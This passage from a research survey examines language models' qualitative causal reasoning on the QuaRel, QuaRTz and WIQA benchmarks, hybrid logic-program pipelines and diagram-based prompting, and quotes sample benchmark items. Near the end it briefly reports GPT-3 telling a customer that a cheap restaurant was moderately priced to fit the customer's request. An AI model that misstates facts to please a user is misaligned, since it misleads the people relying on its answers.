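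Measures of structure have similar weaknesses. A diagram with almost nothing in common with the correct one scored 0.95 on a measure based only on the pattern of signs. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

Human modellers also draw different diagrams from the same text. For the chicken passage, one modeller might add traffic as a fourth quantity, and another might put chicks between eggs and chickens. Both diagrams are reasonable, but an exact comparison with the original would count the new links as errors. Modellers also differ in how much unstated knowledge they add and in how they view the problem. For SD Bot's second test, three modellers coded the 30 answers separately and then settled their differences case by case, so the answer key is a negotiated agreement.

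## How well do language models apply a stated relation to a new situation?

In 2018 and 2019, the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published three sets of questions that test the ability to apply a stated relation to cases the text never mentions. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions or supplied the material for them, so the wording is varied and sometimes odd.

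### Three sets of questions

QuaRel, the dataset that includes the toy car question from section 1, contains 2,771 short stories with two possible answers each. The stories draw on a fixed list of 19 properties, such as friction, speed, heat and distance, and about half of the stories concern friction. Crowdworkers wrote each story around a relation given to them in plain English, for example that objects travel more slowly on surfaces with more friction.

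In one story, Andy slides across a tile floor in socks and thinks about doing the same on the cement outside. The tiles have less friction, and the question is whether the socks will make more or less heat on the cement. Answering it takes three steps:

1. The tiles have less friction than the cement, so the cement has more.
2. More friction makes more heat.
3. The socks make more heat on the cement.

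A reader can easily miss the first step, because the story gives the friction of the tiles and the question asks about the cement.

QuaRTz is not limited to a fixed list of properties. Tafjord and colleagues searched a large collection of texts for words such as "increase" and "faster" and chose 400 sentences that state a qualitative relation. Crowdworkers then wrote 3,864 two-option questions about them. According to one of the sentences, most nutrients in the ocean wash in from the land, so water near the shore tends to contain more of them. In the question, Will takes water from 10 metres offshore and Eric from 2 metres. Whose water probably has the *least* nutrients? The answer is Will's, because his water comes from further out.

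Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*, moved from single relations to whole processes. Their set contains 40,695 questions about 379 short descriptions of processes, such as how a volcano erupts or what the lungs do. Each question introduces a disturbance and asks about its effect. One description explains how wind creates waves, which hit the rocks on a beach and break off tiny pieces. If the wind isn't blowing, will there be more erosion? No wind means smaller waves and smaller waves mean less erosion, so the answer is "less". (The original options were "correct", "opposite" and "no effect", but later researchers usually write "more", "less" and "no effect".)

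The disturbance may also be something the text doesn't mention. For example, a storm leads to more erosion, but the reader has to know that storms bring wind. Other disturbances, such as wildfires, have no effect on this kind of erosion.

To build WIQA, crowdworkers filled in a small signed causal diagram for each description, and a program turned every path in the diagram into a question. The program worked out the answer by multiplying the signs along the path, as in section 2.

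| | QuaRel | QuaRTz | WIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,771 | 3,864 | 40,695 |
| Options | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Source of the relation | a fixed set of relations among 19 properties | one sentence from a text | a description of a process, plus everyday knowledge |
| Links per question | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Score of human readers | 96.4% | 95.0% | 96.3% |

### What a QuaRTz question demands

Tafjord and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the rule that taller people are stronger and three questions that differ by only a word or two:

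| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Sue is taller than Joe, so Sue is... | stronger |
| Sue is shorter than Joe, so Sue is... | weaker |
| Sue is shorter than Joe, so Joe is... | stronger |

The reader has to match the wording, since the rule uses "greater height" and the questions use "taller" and "shorter". The second question reverses the rule's comparison, so the reader also has to reverse the conclusion. The third question reverses the comparison too but asks about the other person, so the reader has to keep track of who is taller to see that the answer is again "stronger".

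Real questions usually differ more from the rule than these do. Tafjord and colleagues analysed 100 of them and found that about 68% expressed the comparison in different words from the rule. About 35% required everyday knowledge to connect the question to the rule, such as knowing that a broken air conditioner means higher temperatures. About 11% required comparing numbers, as with Will and Eric.

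When crowdworkers wrote questions freely, they reversed the rule only about 10% of the time. If a rule mentioned more rain, they tended to ask about more rain, so a program could often find the answer by matching words. A second group of workers therefore rewrote every question to switch its answer, so exactly half of the questions in the set reverse the rule.

### The first results on single relations

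Two of the first systems tested on QuaRel did no better than guessing. One searched 280 GB of text for sentences resembling the question and each option, and scored 48.6%. The other measured how often words such as "faster" and "ice" occur together, and scored 50.5%. These methods fail because changing "more" to "less" reverses the answer but leaves the other words the same.

A program with 142 hand-written grammar rules for the friction questions scored 57.7% on them. It couldn't interpret 66% of the questions and received half a point for each of those, the average result of a guess, so it got roughly 73% of the rest right. It struggled because the language was so varied. Crowdworkers described smooth and rough surfaces in more than 50 ways, including "less bumpy", "slicker" and "easier on my feet".

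The best system of 2018, QuaSP+, used a neural network to translate each question into formal statements, and a small program then derived the answer by rules like those in section 2. An earlier version scored only 56.1%. Tafjord and colleagues found that about 70% of its translation errors came from confusing the two situations in the story, such as the tiles and the cement, which always reverses the answer. QuaSP+ therefore first replaces the names of the situations with labels, so "A ball rolls further on wood than carpet" becomes "A ball rolls further on WORLD1 than WORLD2". This raised the score to 68.7%. The next section covers later work by other researchers, who paired a language model with a logic program on the same questions.

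On QuaRTz, Tafjord and colleagues tested several versions of BERT in 2019. Section 1 gave some of the overall scores, but the split between flipped and unflipped questions is more informative:

| System | All questions (%) | Unflipped (%) | Flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on general science questions | 54.6 | 76.0 | 33.2 |
| BERT trained on QuaRTz, no rule | 68.8 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| BERT trained on QuaRTz, rule found by a search | 73.7 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
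| BERT trained on QuaRTz, correct rule | 79.8 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| People, correct rule | 95.0 | - | - |

The science-trained system looks competent on the unflipped questions but does far worse than chance on the flipped ones, probably because it made the same choice in both cases. For example, a system that connects rain with wet land answers "wetter" whether the question is about more rain or less. A system that never changed its choice between a question and its flipped version would get one of each pair right, so its two scores would add up to 100. The science-trained system's scores add up to 109.2, so it hardly took the direction of the comparison into account. The scores of the best full system, which had to find the rule itself, add up to 147.5.

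Performance on the flipped questions depended mostly on the training data. When Tafjord and colleagues trained BERT only on the questions as crowdworkers first wrote them, it also did worse than chance on the flipped questions. This was expected, because in about 90% of those training examples the direction in the question agreed with the rule, so BERT could answer by matching words. Training on equal numbers of flipped and unflipped questions brought the two scores much closer together, which shows that BERT could learn to reverse a comparison when the training examples required it.

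Some of the remaining gap had little to do with qualitative reasoning. The last three BERT systems in the table were first trained on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from exams, and this general training helped more than the rule did. Without it, the system with the search scored 64.4%, lower than the 68.8% of the RACE-trained system that was given no rules.

But even with the RACE training and the correct rule, BERT got about one question in five wrong, four times as many as people did.

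### Longer chains and absent effects

BERT scored 73.8% on WIQA in 2019. The score varied a lot with the kind of question:

| System | Change in the text (%) | Change from outside (%) | No effect (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching "more" with "more" | 76.3 | 53.6 | 0.3 | 39.4 |
| BERT without the description | 60.3 | 43.7 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| BERT with the description | 79.7 | 56.1 | 89.4 | 73.8 |

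BERT did best on questions whose answer was "no effect", even though that answer in principle requires ruling out every possible connection. BERT could recognise most of these questions without reading the description, because of how the program made them. It took a disturbance from the diagram for a different description, so the two halves of the question often had nothing to do with each other, like wildfires and waves.

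This is much easier than identifying absent effects in research. Models did badly on the "none" cases in EconCausal, where both quantities come from the same study and someone had a reason to expect a connection.

The simplest system in the table answers "correct" when the cause and the effect are both "more" or both "less", and "opposite" otherwise. It was right on 76.3% of the questions about changes in the text, about three points below BERT, which had the slightly harder task of also considering "no effect" as an answer. Even so, a large share of these questions require almost no understanding of the process.

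Models had more difficulty with questions about disturbances that the description didn't mention. About 45% of the change statements that Tandon and colleagues analysed required substantial everyday knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes wildfires less likely or that overfishing means fewer fish lay eggs.

Accuracy also fell as the chain of causes got longer. Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Relevant CommonSense Subgraphs for "What if..." Procedural Reasoning*, give the figures for BERT, for RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text in 2019), and for their own system, MRRG:

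| System | 1 link (%) | 2 links (%) | 3 links (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.6 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| MRRG | 81.0 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Tandon and colleagues attribute the fall to how often ordinary text states each connection. Many sentences connect a cloudy day with less sunshine, but fewer connect it directly with less photosynthesis. A language model that has learned only stated connections will do worse on indirect effects unless it works through the intermediate steps.

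Much of the apparent effect of chain length may come from needing outside knowledge. In the diagrams that crowdworkers filled in, a chain within the description has at most two links, so a three-link question has to start from a disturbance outside it. BERT got 56.1% of all the outside questions right and 59.5% of the three-link ones, so among outside questions the longest chains were no harder than the shorter ones.

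Comparing BERT's answers with each other gives better evidence that it wasn't following causal chains. If it answered that wind increases waves and that waves increase erosion, it should also have answered that wind increases erosion. Tandon and colleagues checked sets of answers like these and found that the models were far less consistent than people.

### What later models scored

For a few years, researchers improved WIQA scores by adding knowledge or rules to models like BERT. Logic-Guided, a 2020 system, trained on extra questions that followed logically from the existing ones, partly to make its answers more consistent. It reached 78.5% on the original test questions. Another system, MRRG, reached 80.1% on the same questions, and a larger version of MRRG reached 83.0% on a second test set of 3,003 questions.

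MRRG gets its extra knowledge from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts. One question asks how nutrient-rich soil affects the number of seeds a plant produces, and the description doesn't mention nutrients. MRRG retrieves ConceptNet's links between nutrients and soil and between soil and seeds, and passes them to the neural network along with the text. These links record only that two things are related, not whether one raises or lowers the other, so the neural network still has to work out the direction from the text and its training.

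Zheng and Kordjamshidi's system was more accurate than BERT almost only on questions about changes the text doesn't mention, where it scored 69.9% and BERT scored 56.1%. On questions about changes the text does mention, the two were nearly equal, at 79.9% and 79.7%.

The largest group of later scores on QuaRel and QuaRTz comes from *Vera* (2023), which introduces a model, also called Vera, that estimates how plausible a statement is. To compare it with other models, the researchers turned each question into two statements, one for each option. The question about Sue and Joe would become "Sue is shorter than Joe so Joe is stronger" and the same sentence with "weaker". Each model scored the two statements separately, and the option with the higher score counted as its answer.

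| Model | QuaRel (%) | QuaRTz (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002, 2022) | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-4, five worked examples with reasoning | 82 | 87 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters (Google, 2022) | 92.8 | 82.0 |
| Vera, 5 billion parameters (2023) | 93.9 | 84.9 |

(Parameters are the internal numbers that a model learns in training.)

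Some of the scores in the table may reflect earlier exposure to the questions, because Flan-T5 and Vera trained on questions from QuaRel and QuaRTz, and the GPT models may have seen them as well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer only yes or no, and when a model gave the same answer for both statements, one was chosen at random. The researchers warn that this may underestimate both models. GPT-4's scores are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions per set. With so few questions, the difference between 80% and 87% could easily be chance.

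The models also never saw the rule, so the fair comparison for QuaRTz is with the 68.8% that BERT scored without a rule, not its 73.7% or 79.8%. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than that, or 18 with worked examples. In the terms of section 1, this is an improvement in *knowing* relations, and it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have applied a stated relation.

Recent WIQA scores come only from small models. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 212 questions. They left out all questions whose correct answer was "no effect". With an instruction to reason step by step, the models scored as follows:

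| Model | Change in the text (%) | Change from outside (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025) | 55.7 | 47.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 54.7 | 45.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 40.6 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B (2023) | 34.9 | 27.4 | 31.1 |

These scores are lower than BERT's in 2019, but BERT had trained on nearly 30,000 WIQA questions, and these models had no such training. The options also still included "no effect", which was never correct, so models lost points whenever they chose this cautious answer. Guessing evenly among the three options would have scored 33%, and Baichuan2 scored below that.

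*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) used the same kind of selection, with 212 questions and no description of the process. The models had to answer directly with "more" or "less". Llama 3.1 8B got 56.1% right, Ministral 3 8B, a 2025 model, got 44.3%, and Mistral 7B got 31.1%. Llama got the best score, 67.9%, with an added method that first builds a causal diagram. The next section considers this method.

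Mistral scored 31% on 212 questions, too far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options to be bad luck. Either the model systematically reversed the direction, perhaps because of WIQA's wording, or it didn't really have only two options. The second explanation is plausible because the scores that Lan and colleagues report for Llama and Mistral on three step-by-step methods are identical to the last decimal to those of Li and colleagues, whose questions offered three options. If these figures come from the earlier test, part of the improvement that Lan and colleagues report could come from removing an option.

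There seem to be no published scores on WIQA or QuaRTz for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and probably none on QuaRel either. In 2025 Lian and Forbus tested Phi-4 on QuaRTz's rules but not on its questions. Published results for large models therefore effectively end with GPT-4 in 2023.

The leading models would almost certainly do much better now. By early 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash got every passage right in the section 5 tests with invented words. Some passages include sentences such as "the fewer frimbulators, the fewer whatajigs", which require much the same reasoning as a flipped question. Many QuaRTz questions are hard because they also require everyday knowledge, which the section 5 tests don't cover, but large models have a great deal of it.

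### What these questions leave out

A high score on these sets would still leave several abilities untested. Each QuaRTz question requires applying one relation once, with no chaining. Tafjord and colleagues expected chains to matter only for a system working with a much larger collection of texts. WIQA has chains of at most three links, and the simple rule of matching "more" with "more" does well on many of them.

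QuaRel, QuaRTz and WIQA almost never test opposing effects. A QuaRel or QuaRTz question rests on one relation. A WIQA question follows one path through a diagram, so the program that wrote the questions never had to combine a positive path with a negative one. Trade-offs like the mug price in section 3 don't arise, and "it depends" is never the right answer. A model could score 100% on all three datasets and still give a confident wrong answer whenever two effects compete.

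The questions also assume that the rule applies. One QuaRTz rule is that bigger stars produce more energy, so their surfaces are hotter. This holds for stars in the main stage of their lives, but red giants are enormous and have relatively cool surfaces. The matching question compares the Sun with a smaller star, and the reader is supposed to apply the rule without asking what kind of star it is. Someone who knew more astronomy might reasonably hesitate, but none of the answer choices allows for uncertainty.

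When a question has only two options, a model that misinterprets it will often still choose the right answer by luck. QuaSP+ translates each question into formal statements, so its interpretations can be checked separately from its answers. On the QuaRel test questions, its statements exactly matched the official ones 43.8% of the time, but it chose the right answer 68.7% of the time. So more than a third of its right answers came from interpretations that didn't match the official ones, though a few of these may have been different ways of writing the same thing.

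Two mistakes can also cancel out, as they did for signs in a chain in section 2. Given the question "Sue is shorter than Joe, so Joe is...", a model that misreads "shorter" as "taller" and also mixes up Sue and Joe will answer "stronger", which is correct. Tandon and colleagues built a collection of explanations that records which sentences of a description each disturbance affects, and in which direction, but WIQA's score doesn't depend on them.

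*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on 220 open-ended what-if questions. Models write out an explanation, a program converts it into a causal diagram, and the scoring checks the individual links as well as the conclusion, because a plausible conclusion can rest on an explanation that leaves out mechanisms or reverses the direction of a cause.

Finally, some WIQA questions are confusingly worded because the program that generated them joined phrases from the diagrams without adjusting the grammar. One question asks how more available land will affect "less igneous rock forming". The official answer is "less", because the land makes "less rock forming" less likely, which means more rock will form. A model that correctly predicts more rock and answers "more" gets no credit. Other questions are barely intelligible, such as one about how having less DNA will affect "hurting the DNA to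 replicate properly".

Five workers answered each test question, and Tandon and colleagues dropped the questions on which no three workers agreed, about 12%. This improved the test by removing some of the worst cases, but it probably also helped people reach 96.3%, because the dropped questions were ones that divided human readers. The training questions didn't go through this check.

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, rewrite their 212 questions in clearer English. The DNA question became whether less DNA leads to more replication errors, fewer, or the same number. The new wording is a clear improvement, but the rewriting instructions included the correct answer. A model given the answer may phrase the question in a way that hints at it, or change the question to fit the answer. Li and colleagues checked a random sample of the rewritten questions by hand for grammar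 and clarity.

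## Does a separate reasoning program or an explicit diagram improve the answers?

A language model that answers a QuaRel or WIQA question directly has to read the text, find or recall the relation, and work out the direction all at once. Researchers have tried separating these tasks. In some experiments the language model only reads the text, and a symbolic system like those in section 2 does the reasoning. In others the model writes out a causal diagram before the question is answered. So far this has helped models that read well but reason badly, with little benefit for models that lack the necessary knowledge.

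### A logic program for QuaRel

*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes STAR, a system that combines OpenAI's GPT-3 with a logic program. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, Curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and Davinci (about 175 billion), to translate a QuaRel question into three short formal statements, one for what the story reports and one for each answer option.

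In the toy car question from section 1, the car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the options are that the carpet has more resistance or that the floor does. The prompt labels the floor "world1" and the carpet "world2". The correct translation is:

- observation: distance is higher in world1
- option A: friction is higher in world2
- option B: friction is higher in world1

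The logic program then chooses an answer using answer set programming, in which a person writes facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them. The facts include handwritten signs, for example that friction and heat rise together and that friction and speed move in opposite directions. Under one of the rules, if two properties have a negative sign and one is higher in one world, the other is higher in the other world. Distance and friction have a negative sign, and distance is higher on the wood floor, so friction is higher on the carpet and the program picks option A.

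The program can use each sign in both directions. That suits questions that compare two worlds, but it would give wrong predictions about interventions, such as towing the snowboarder in the example from section 2.

For comparison, Rajasekharan and colleagues also fine-tuned Curie and Davinci to answer the questions directly. These are the scores on the test questions, with the friction questions also shown separately:

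| Model | All, direct (%) | All, STAR (%) | Friction, direct (%) | Friction, STAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 63.5 | 85.2 | 52.7 | 85.9 |
| Davinci | 90.5 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |

On a second set of questions held back from training, Davinci did slightly better without the logic program, at 93.1% against 90.6%.

### Why only the smaller model gained

Curie must have translated most questions correctly to score 85.2% with STAR, so it could usually tell which properties a question was about and which world had more of each. It was weak at combining that information with the right sign, and without the program it did little better than chance on friction questions. Davinci could already combine the two, so the program did not help it.

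Some of Curie's gain may have come from the training, though. The direct version was trained only on the correct answer to each question, while the STAR version was trained on QuaRel's formal statements, which spell out the properties, directions and worlds and so contain much more information per question. Rajasekharan and colleagues don't report the fairer test of training Curie to write the same statements and then choose the answer itself.

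The translator also matters a lot. STAR splits the work in the same way as QuaSP+ (section 6), but it scored 16.5 points higher with Curie as the translator and 21.8 points higher with Davinci. The prompt also made the translation easier because it identified which thing was world1 and which was world2, which an early version of QuaSP+ often got wrong.

QuaRel's fixed list of 19 properties makes the task easier still. Each statement names one property, one direction and one world, so there are only 19 × 2 × 2 = 76 possible statements, and the translation is close to a multiple-choice question. The short list also makes it practical to write the sign for each pair of properties by hand, because there are only 171 pairs. A list of 1,000 properties would have 499,500. Most of those signs could be inferred by chaining others, but then every sign in a chain would have to be right.

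The program can't use a statement about a property outside the list. In one kind of error, the story mentions smoke, and the model writes "smoke" where the official statement has "heat". A person would accept this reading, but the program has no facts about smoke. Rajasekharan and colleagues suggest adding training examples for the less common properties. That would help with QuaRel, but not with QuaRTz, which has no fixed list.

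### Splitting a story into two situations

In 2025, the Northwestern group that built Companion, the symbolic system from section 4, tried out a pipeline for QuaRel that uses a large general knowledge base instead of a short list. One prompt gives the language model Phi-4 three tasks:

1. Split the story into two events that can be compared.
2. Name the quantity the question asks about, and say which event has more of it if option A is right.
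3. Name another quantity that differs between the events, and say which event has more of it.

The prompt also tells the model not to solve the problem. In the planned system, Companion then parses the two descriptions and finds the relevant signs in its knowledge base. It aligns the two events by analogy and uses the known difference between them to infer how the quantity in question differs. This was pilot work on a few examples, and the group published no scores.

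One example is the snowboarding question from section 2, which asks whether snow or ice is smoother. Phi-4 split the story into "Mike snowboarding on snow" and "Mike snowboarding on ice". It identified smoothness as the quantity to compare and lower friction on the ice as the known difference.

But the story says only that Mike was faster on the ice and never mentions friction. Getting from speed to friction is half of the reasoning the program was supposed to do, and Phi-4 did it during the extraction, despite the instruction. The result is correct, but a person checking the program's steps would see "friction is lower on the ice" as if the story had stated it. Phi-4 may have inferred it from the speeds, or it may have relied on the common knowledge that ice is slippery. In a story where Mike was faster on the snow, that common knowledge would point to the wrong surface.

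The number codes in the prompt are another possible source of error, because 1 has two meanings. For the quantity in question, it means that option A implies more of that quantity in the *first* event. For the known difference, it means more in the *second* event. Friction falls from snow to ice, so the program infers that smoothness rises and codes this as 1. Phi-4 also codes smoothness as 1, because option A is snow, the first event. A program that matched the two 1s would wrongly answer "snow", so it has to reverse one of the codes before comparing them.

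Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the extraction. After one such change, Phi-4 described the second event as "Mike hitting a piece of ice", which could mean a collision. In another QuaRel question, John and Rita go for a run, Rita stops to rest on a bench, and the task is to say who has run farther after 20 minutes. Olmo2, another openly available model, reduced this to "John runs" and "Rita rests", which leaves out Rita's running. The answer would still be John, so the mistake would not lower a multiple-choice score.

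Forbus has since written *Neurosymbolic Qualitative Model Formulation from Natural Language: An Experiment*, which was accepted at the 2026 International Workshop on Qualitative Reasoning at IJCAI in Bremen.

### Choosing physical laws from a database

Suzuki and Yoshioka, in a paper for the International Workshop on Qualitative Reasoning (2024), used GPT-4 to help build a complete qualitative model that a program could simulate. Their one example is a spring attached to a wall. Someone stretches it and releases it on a rough floor. The method has three steps:

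1. GPT-4 lists the objects and surfaces and explains what kinds of motion will occur. Here these are movement along a surface, spring movement and friction.
2. The names of these processes serve as search terms for a database that Suzuki and Yoshioka had prepared. It supplies the physical laws, the quantities they involve and the relations between them.
3. GPT-4 gives the starting sign of each quantity. The spring's position is + (stretched away from the wall), its velocity is 0 and its acceleration is - (towards the wall). A simulator then works out which states can follow.

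The simulator found 15 states. The spring can oscillate, and friction can stop it at its natural length or when it is longer or shorter. The signs don't determine where it stops, because that depends on how strong the friction is.

People wrote the qualitative relations beforehand, and GPT-4 picked out which ones applied. Between the steps, people also extracted the information from GPT-4's answers by hand and reworded its descriptions of physical laws to match the database. The list of starting signs has a + for static friction, while GPT-4's printed answer gives zero.

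GPT-4 also got the direction of a force wrong. When asked which force static friction was resisting, it correctly named the pull of the stretched spring but said the pull was away from the wall. The mistake did not affect the simulation, because the simulator received only the sign from a later answer, which was correct, but the method has no check that would have caught it.

### Drawing the diagram before answering

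*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the causes in a story or fall back on what they already believe. The stories connect events in a chain. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually happy, which improves her thinking. The model is asked whether the stressful job leads to increased happiness. In the story it does, although most people would expect the opposite. The questions are only about whether one event leads to another, so the links are not labeled positive or negative.

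One study compared three ways of getting an answer. In the first, the model answers directly. In the second, it reasons step by step before answering. In the third, the model receives the list of events but not the question, and writes down the whole causal diagram. A program then answers the question by following the arrows.

Some of the stories used sentences from Wikipedia and other web pages, and others used sentences that a language model had generated for real causal links. The main results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

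| Story | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Diagram and program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences, fits the model's beliefs | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Generated sentences, conflicts with them | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, fits the model's beliefs | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, conflicts with them | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

When a story conflicted with GPT-4o's beliefs, the diagram raised accuracy by 41 points on the real sentences. GPT-4o could therefore draw the right diagram from the text, but it didn't use the same information when it answered directly.

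GPT-4o made similar errors when a story presented events out of causal order, because it tended to treat whatever came first in the text as the cause. One story describes a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. The diagram method was about as accurate on such stories as on stories told in causal order. But the improvement disappeared entirely when GPT-4o received both its own diagram and the story and answered the question itself.

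That last result is good evidence for a separate program, since the diagram helped only when the program answered without using the story. A model can ignore a diagram in its prompt, as it can any other text.

The test also made extraction easier than usual. The model received a list of the events, so it didn't have to decide what the quantities were, which was the hardest part of extraction for Companion in section 4. The wording was clear enough that three graduate students could recover the right order from more than 98% of 150 sampled stories. The diagram gave no significant improvement in stories where one event has several effects or causes.

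The score also rewards answers that agree with the story, even if the story is wrong, as with the belief about mango in section 4. The diagram is therefore more useful for finding out what a text claims than for deciding what to feed a baby, where the model's own knowledge would be more helpful.

### Training models to write diagrams

Li and colleagues trained small models to write a diagram as part of every answer, rather than asking for one in the prompt. A model lists the quantities and the arrows between them, explains its reasoning, and then gives the answer. It uses no separate program.

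The training questions came from CLADDER, a set of questions about small invented worlds. In one, a husband and a wife may each set an alarm clock, and whether he sets it affects whether she does. The question is whether his setting it makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his effect on her. The text gives all the probabilities. His setting it raises the chance of ringing from 8% to 41% if she hasn't set it, and from 54% to 86% if she has. She sets it 74% of the time when he doesn't, so his average effect is 0.26 × 0.33 + 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.32, which is positive, and the answer is yes.

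DeepSeek-R1 wrote the diagrams and explanations for the training examples, and Li and colleagues kept those that reached the official answer. They expanded the remaining 6,357 examples to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the quantities and arrows. They tested the trained models on other CLADDER questions and on the 212 WIQA questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded after seeing the correct answers (section 6). The table compares three versions of each model: the untrained one with its best prompting method, one trained only on questions and answers, and one trained on diagrams, explanations and answers.

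| Model | CLADDER: untrained (%) | CLADDER: answers only (%) | CLADDER: with diagrams (%) | WIQA: untrained (%) | WIQA: answers only (%) | WIQA: with diagrams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 52.4 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 41.5 | 38.7 | 44.8 |

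The CLADDER gains are large, but training on answers alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of Llama's gain. Adding diagrams and written explanations made a bigger difference for Mistral and the DeepSeek model. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two, because the answers-only version left out both. Perhaps practice at explaining the steps would have worked as well without the diagrams.

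On WIQA, three of the four models gained only about three points over the best prompting method. Llama's gain was seven more correct answers out of 212, well within the margin of error of seven percentage points that Li and colleagues give for a sample of this size. Baichuan2 gained much more but reached only 50%, the average score from guessing between "more" and "less". It may mainly have learned to stop choosing "no effect", which was never the right answer.

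So little probably carried over for two reasons. CLADDER questions state every arrow, so drawing the diagram is mostly copying, while WIQA questions often require everyday knowledge to find the links. The diagrams also have no signs, so they show that the husband affects the alarm but not whether he makes it more or less likely to ring. In CLADDER, the model gets the direction from the probabilities. WIQA has no probabilities, so a diagram without signs isn't enough to determine whether the answer is "more" or "less".

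The diagram method that Lan and colleagues tested on WIQA did better. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 25 more of the 212 questions correctly with it. That gain is probably too large to be luck, but the doubts about that test in section 6 also apply here.

### Asking for strengths instead of signs

Section 3 showed that signs can't settle a trade-off without some information about the strength of each effect. A language model might be able to supply the strengths while people supply the diagram. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear-LLM-SCM* with seven published diagrams on subjects such as food security, consumer spending and algae in lakes. For each quantity, a model received the direct causes, their units and their possible ranges, and had to write a linear equation. They ran each model 25 times on each diagram and compared the coefficients with the published ones.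 The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off.

One answer shows how a model can get a plausible direction and an absurd amount. It was for yearly income, in units of $10,000:

income = -10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × (1 if the person owns a home, otherwise 0)

Both signs are reasonable, but the equation gives a 40-year-old renter an income of -10 + 60 = 50 units, or $500,000 a year. An automatic check rejected equations that could give values outside the permitted range, but this one passed because the range went up to $5 million.

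Yamaoka and colleagues don't report sign errors separately, but some can be counted from two of their error measures. Both measures scale the coefficients of each equation to a total length of 1, so a quantity with only one cause has a coefficient of either 1 or -1. A wrong sign then adds (1 - (-1))² = 4 to the squared error, and a correct sign adds nothing. One of the measures leaves out quantities with a single cause, so the difference between the two squared measures is 4 for each reversed sign among those quantities.

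With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.049 and 0.447 on the two measures for the food security diagram, which has only four quantities. The squares of these scores differ by 4.2 - 0.2 = 4, so the model reversed one sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores imply that it made the same error in nearly every run. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.628 on both measures, so it got that sign right.

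Another measure checks whether a model correctly ranks the causes of a quantity from the most negative coefficient to the most positive. It can also miss sign errors. If the published coefficients are -2 and 3 and a model gives 0.2 and 0.5, the order is correct but one sign is wrong.

The coefficients were also unstable, with the three larger models giving different answers from run to run even at a temperature of 0. A program that used these numbers to settle a trade-off could therefore give "+" in one run and "-" in the next for the same story and diagram. Yamaoka and colleagues also tried adding a false link to the consumer spending diagram in four different places. Each time, the scaled error rose for Gemini and both Llama models but fell for GPT-5.4, for no obvious reason.

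### When is a separate program worth the trouble?

A separate program lets readers inspect the steps. Rajasekharan and colleagues could find the "smoke" error because STAR had written down its interpretation, while the direct version of Davinci gave only an answer. Their system also prints a proof for each answer. In one arithmetic problem, Joan has 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The proof correctly concludes that Joan gave away 43, but one line wrongly lists Sam, rather than Joan, as having 27. This may only be a misprint in the paper, but a reader could not detect this kind of mistake from the answer alone.

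Errors are also easier to repair in a separate reasoning program. If someone entered the wrong sign for the relation between speed and loudness, correcting that one fact would fix the answer to every question that depends on it. Correcting the same error in a language model would require retraining it or changing the prompt, and either could affect other answers.

The third advantage is that the conclusion is right whenever the statements and signs are right. Language models can misstate facts to fit a request. When Rajasekharan and colleagues gave GPT-3 a database of restaurants, it told a customer who wanted a higher price that a cheap restaurant was moderately priced. The version with a logic program recommended only restaurants that matched the database.

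However, reliable reasoning doesn't correct a wrong translation. STAR with Davinci got 9.5% of the test questions wrong, the same as Davinci alone, and its mistakes must have come from the translation or the handwritten facts. Similarly, a reader can inspect only what the language model wrote down, and in the snowboarding example it didn't write down the step from speed to friction.

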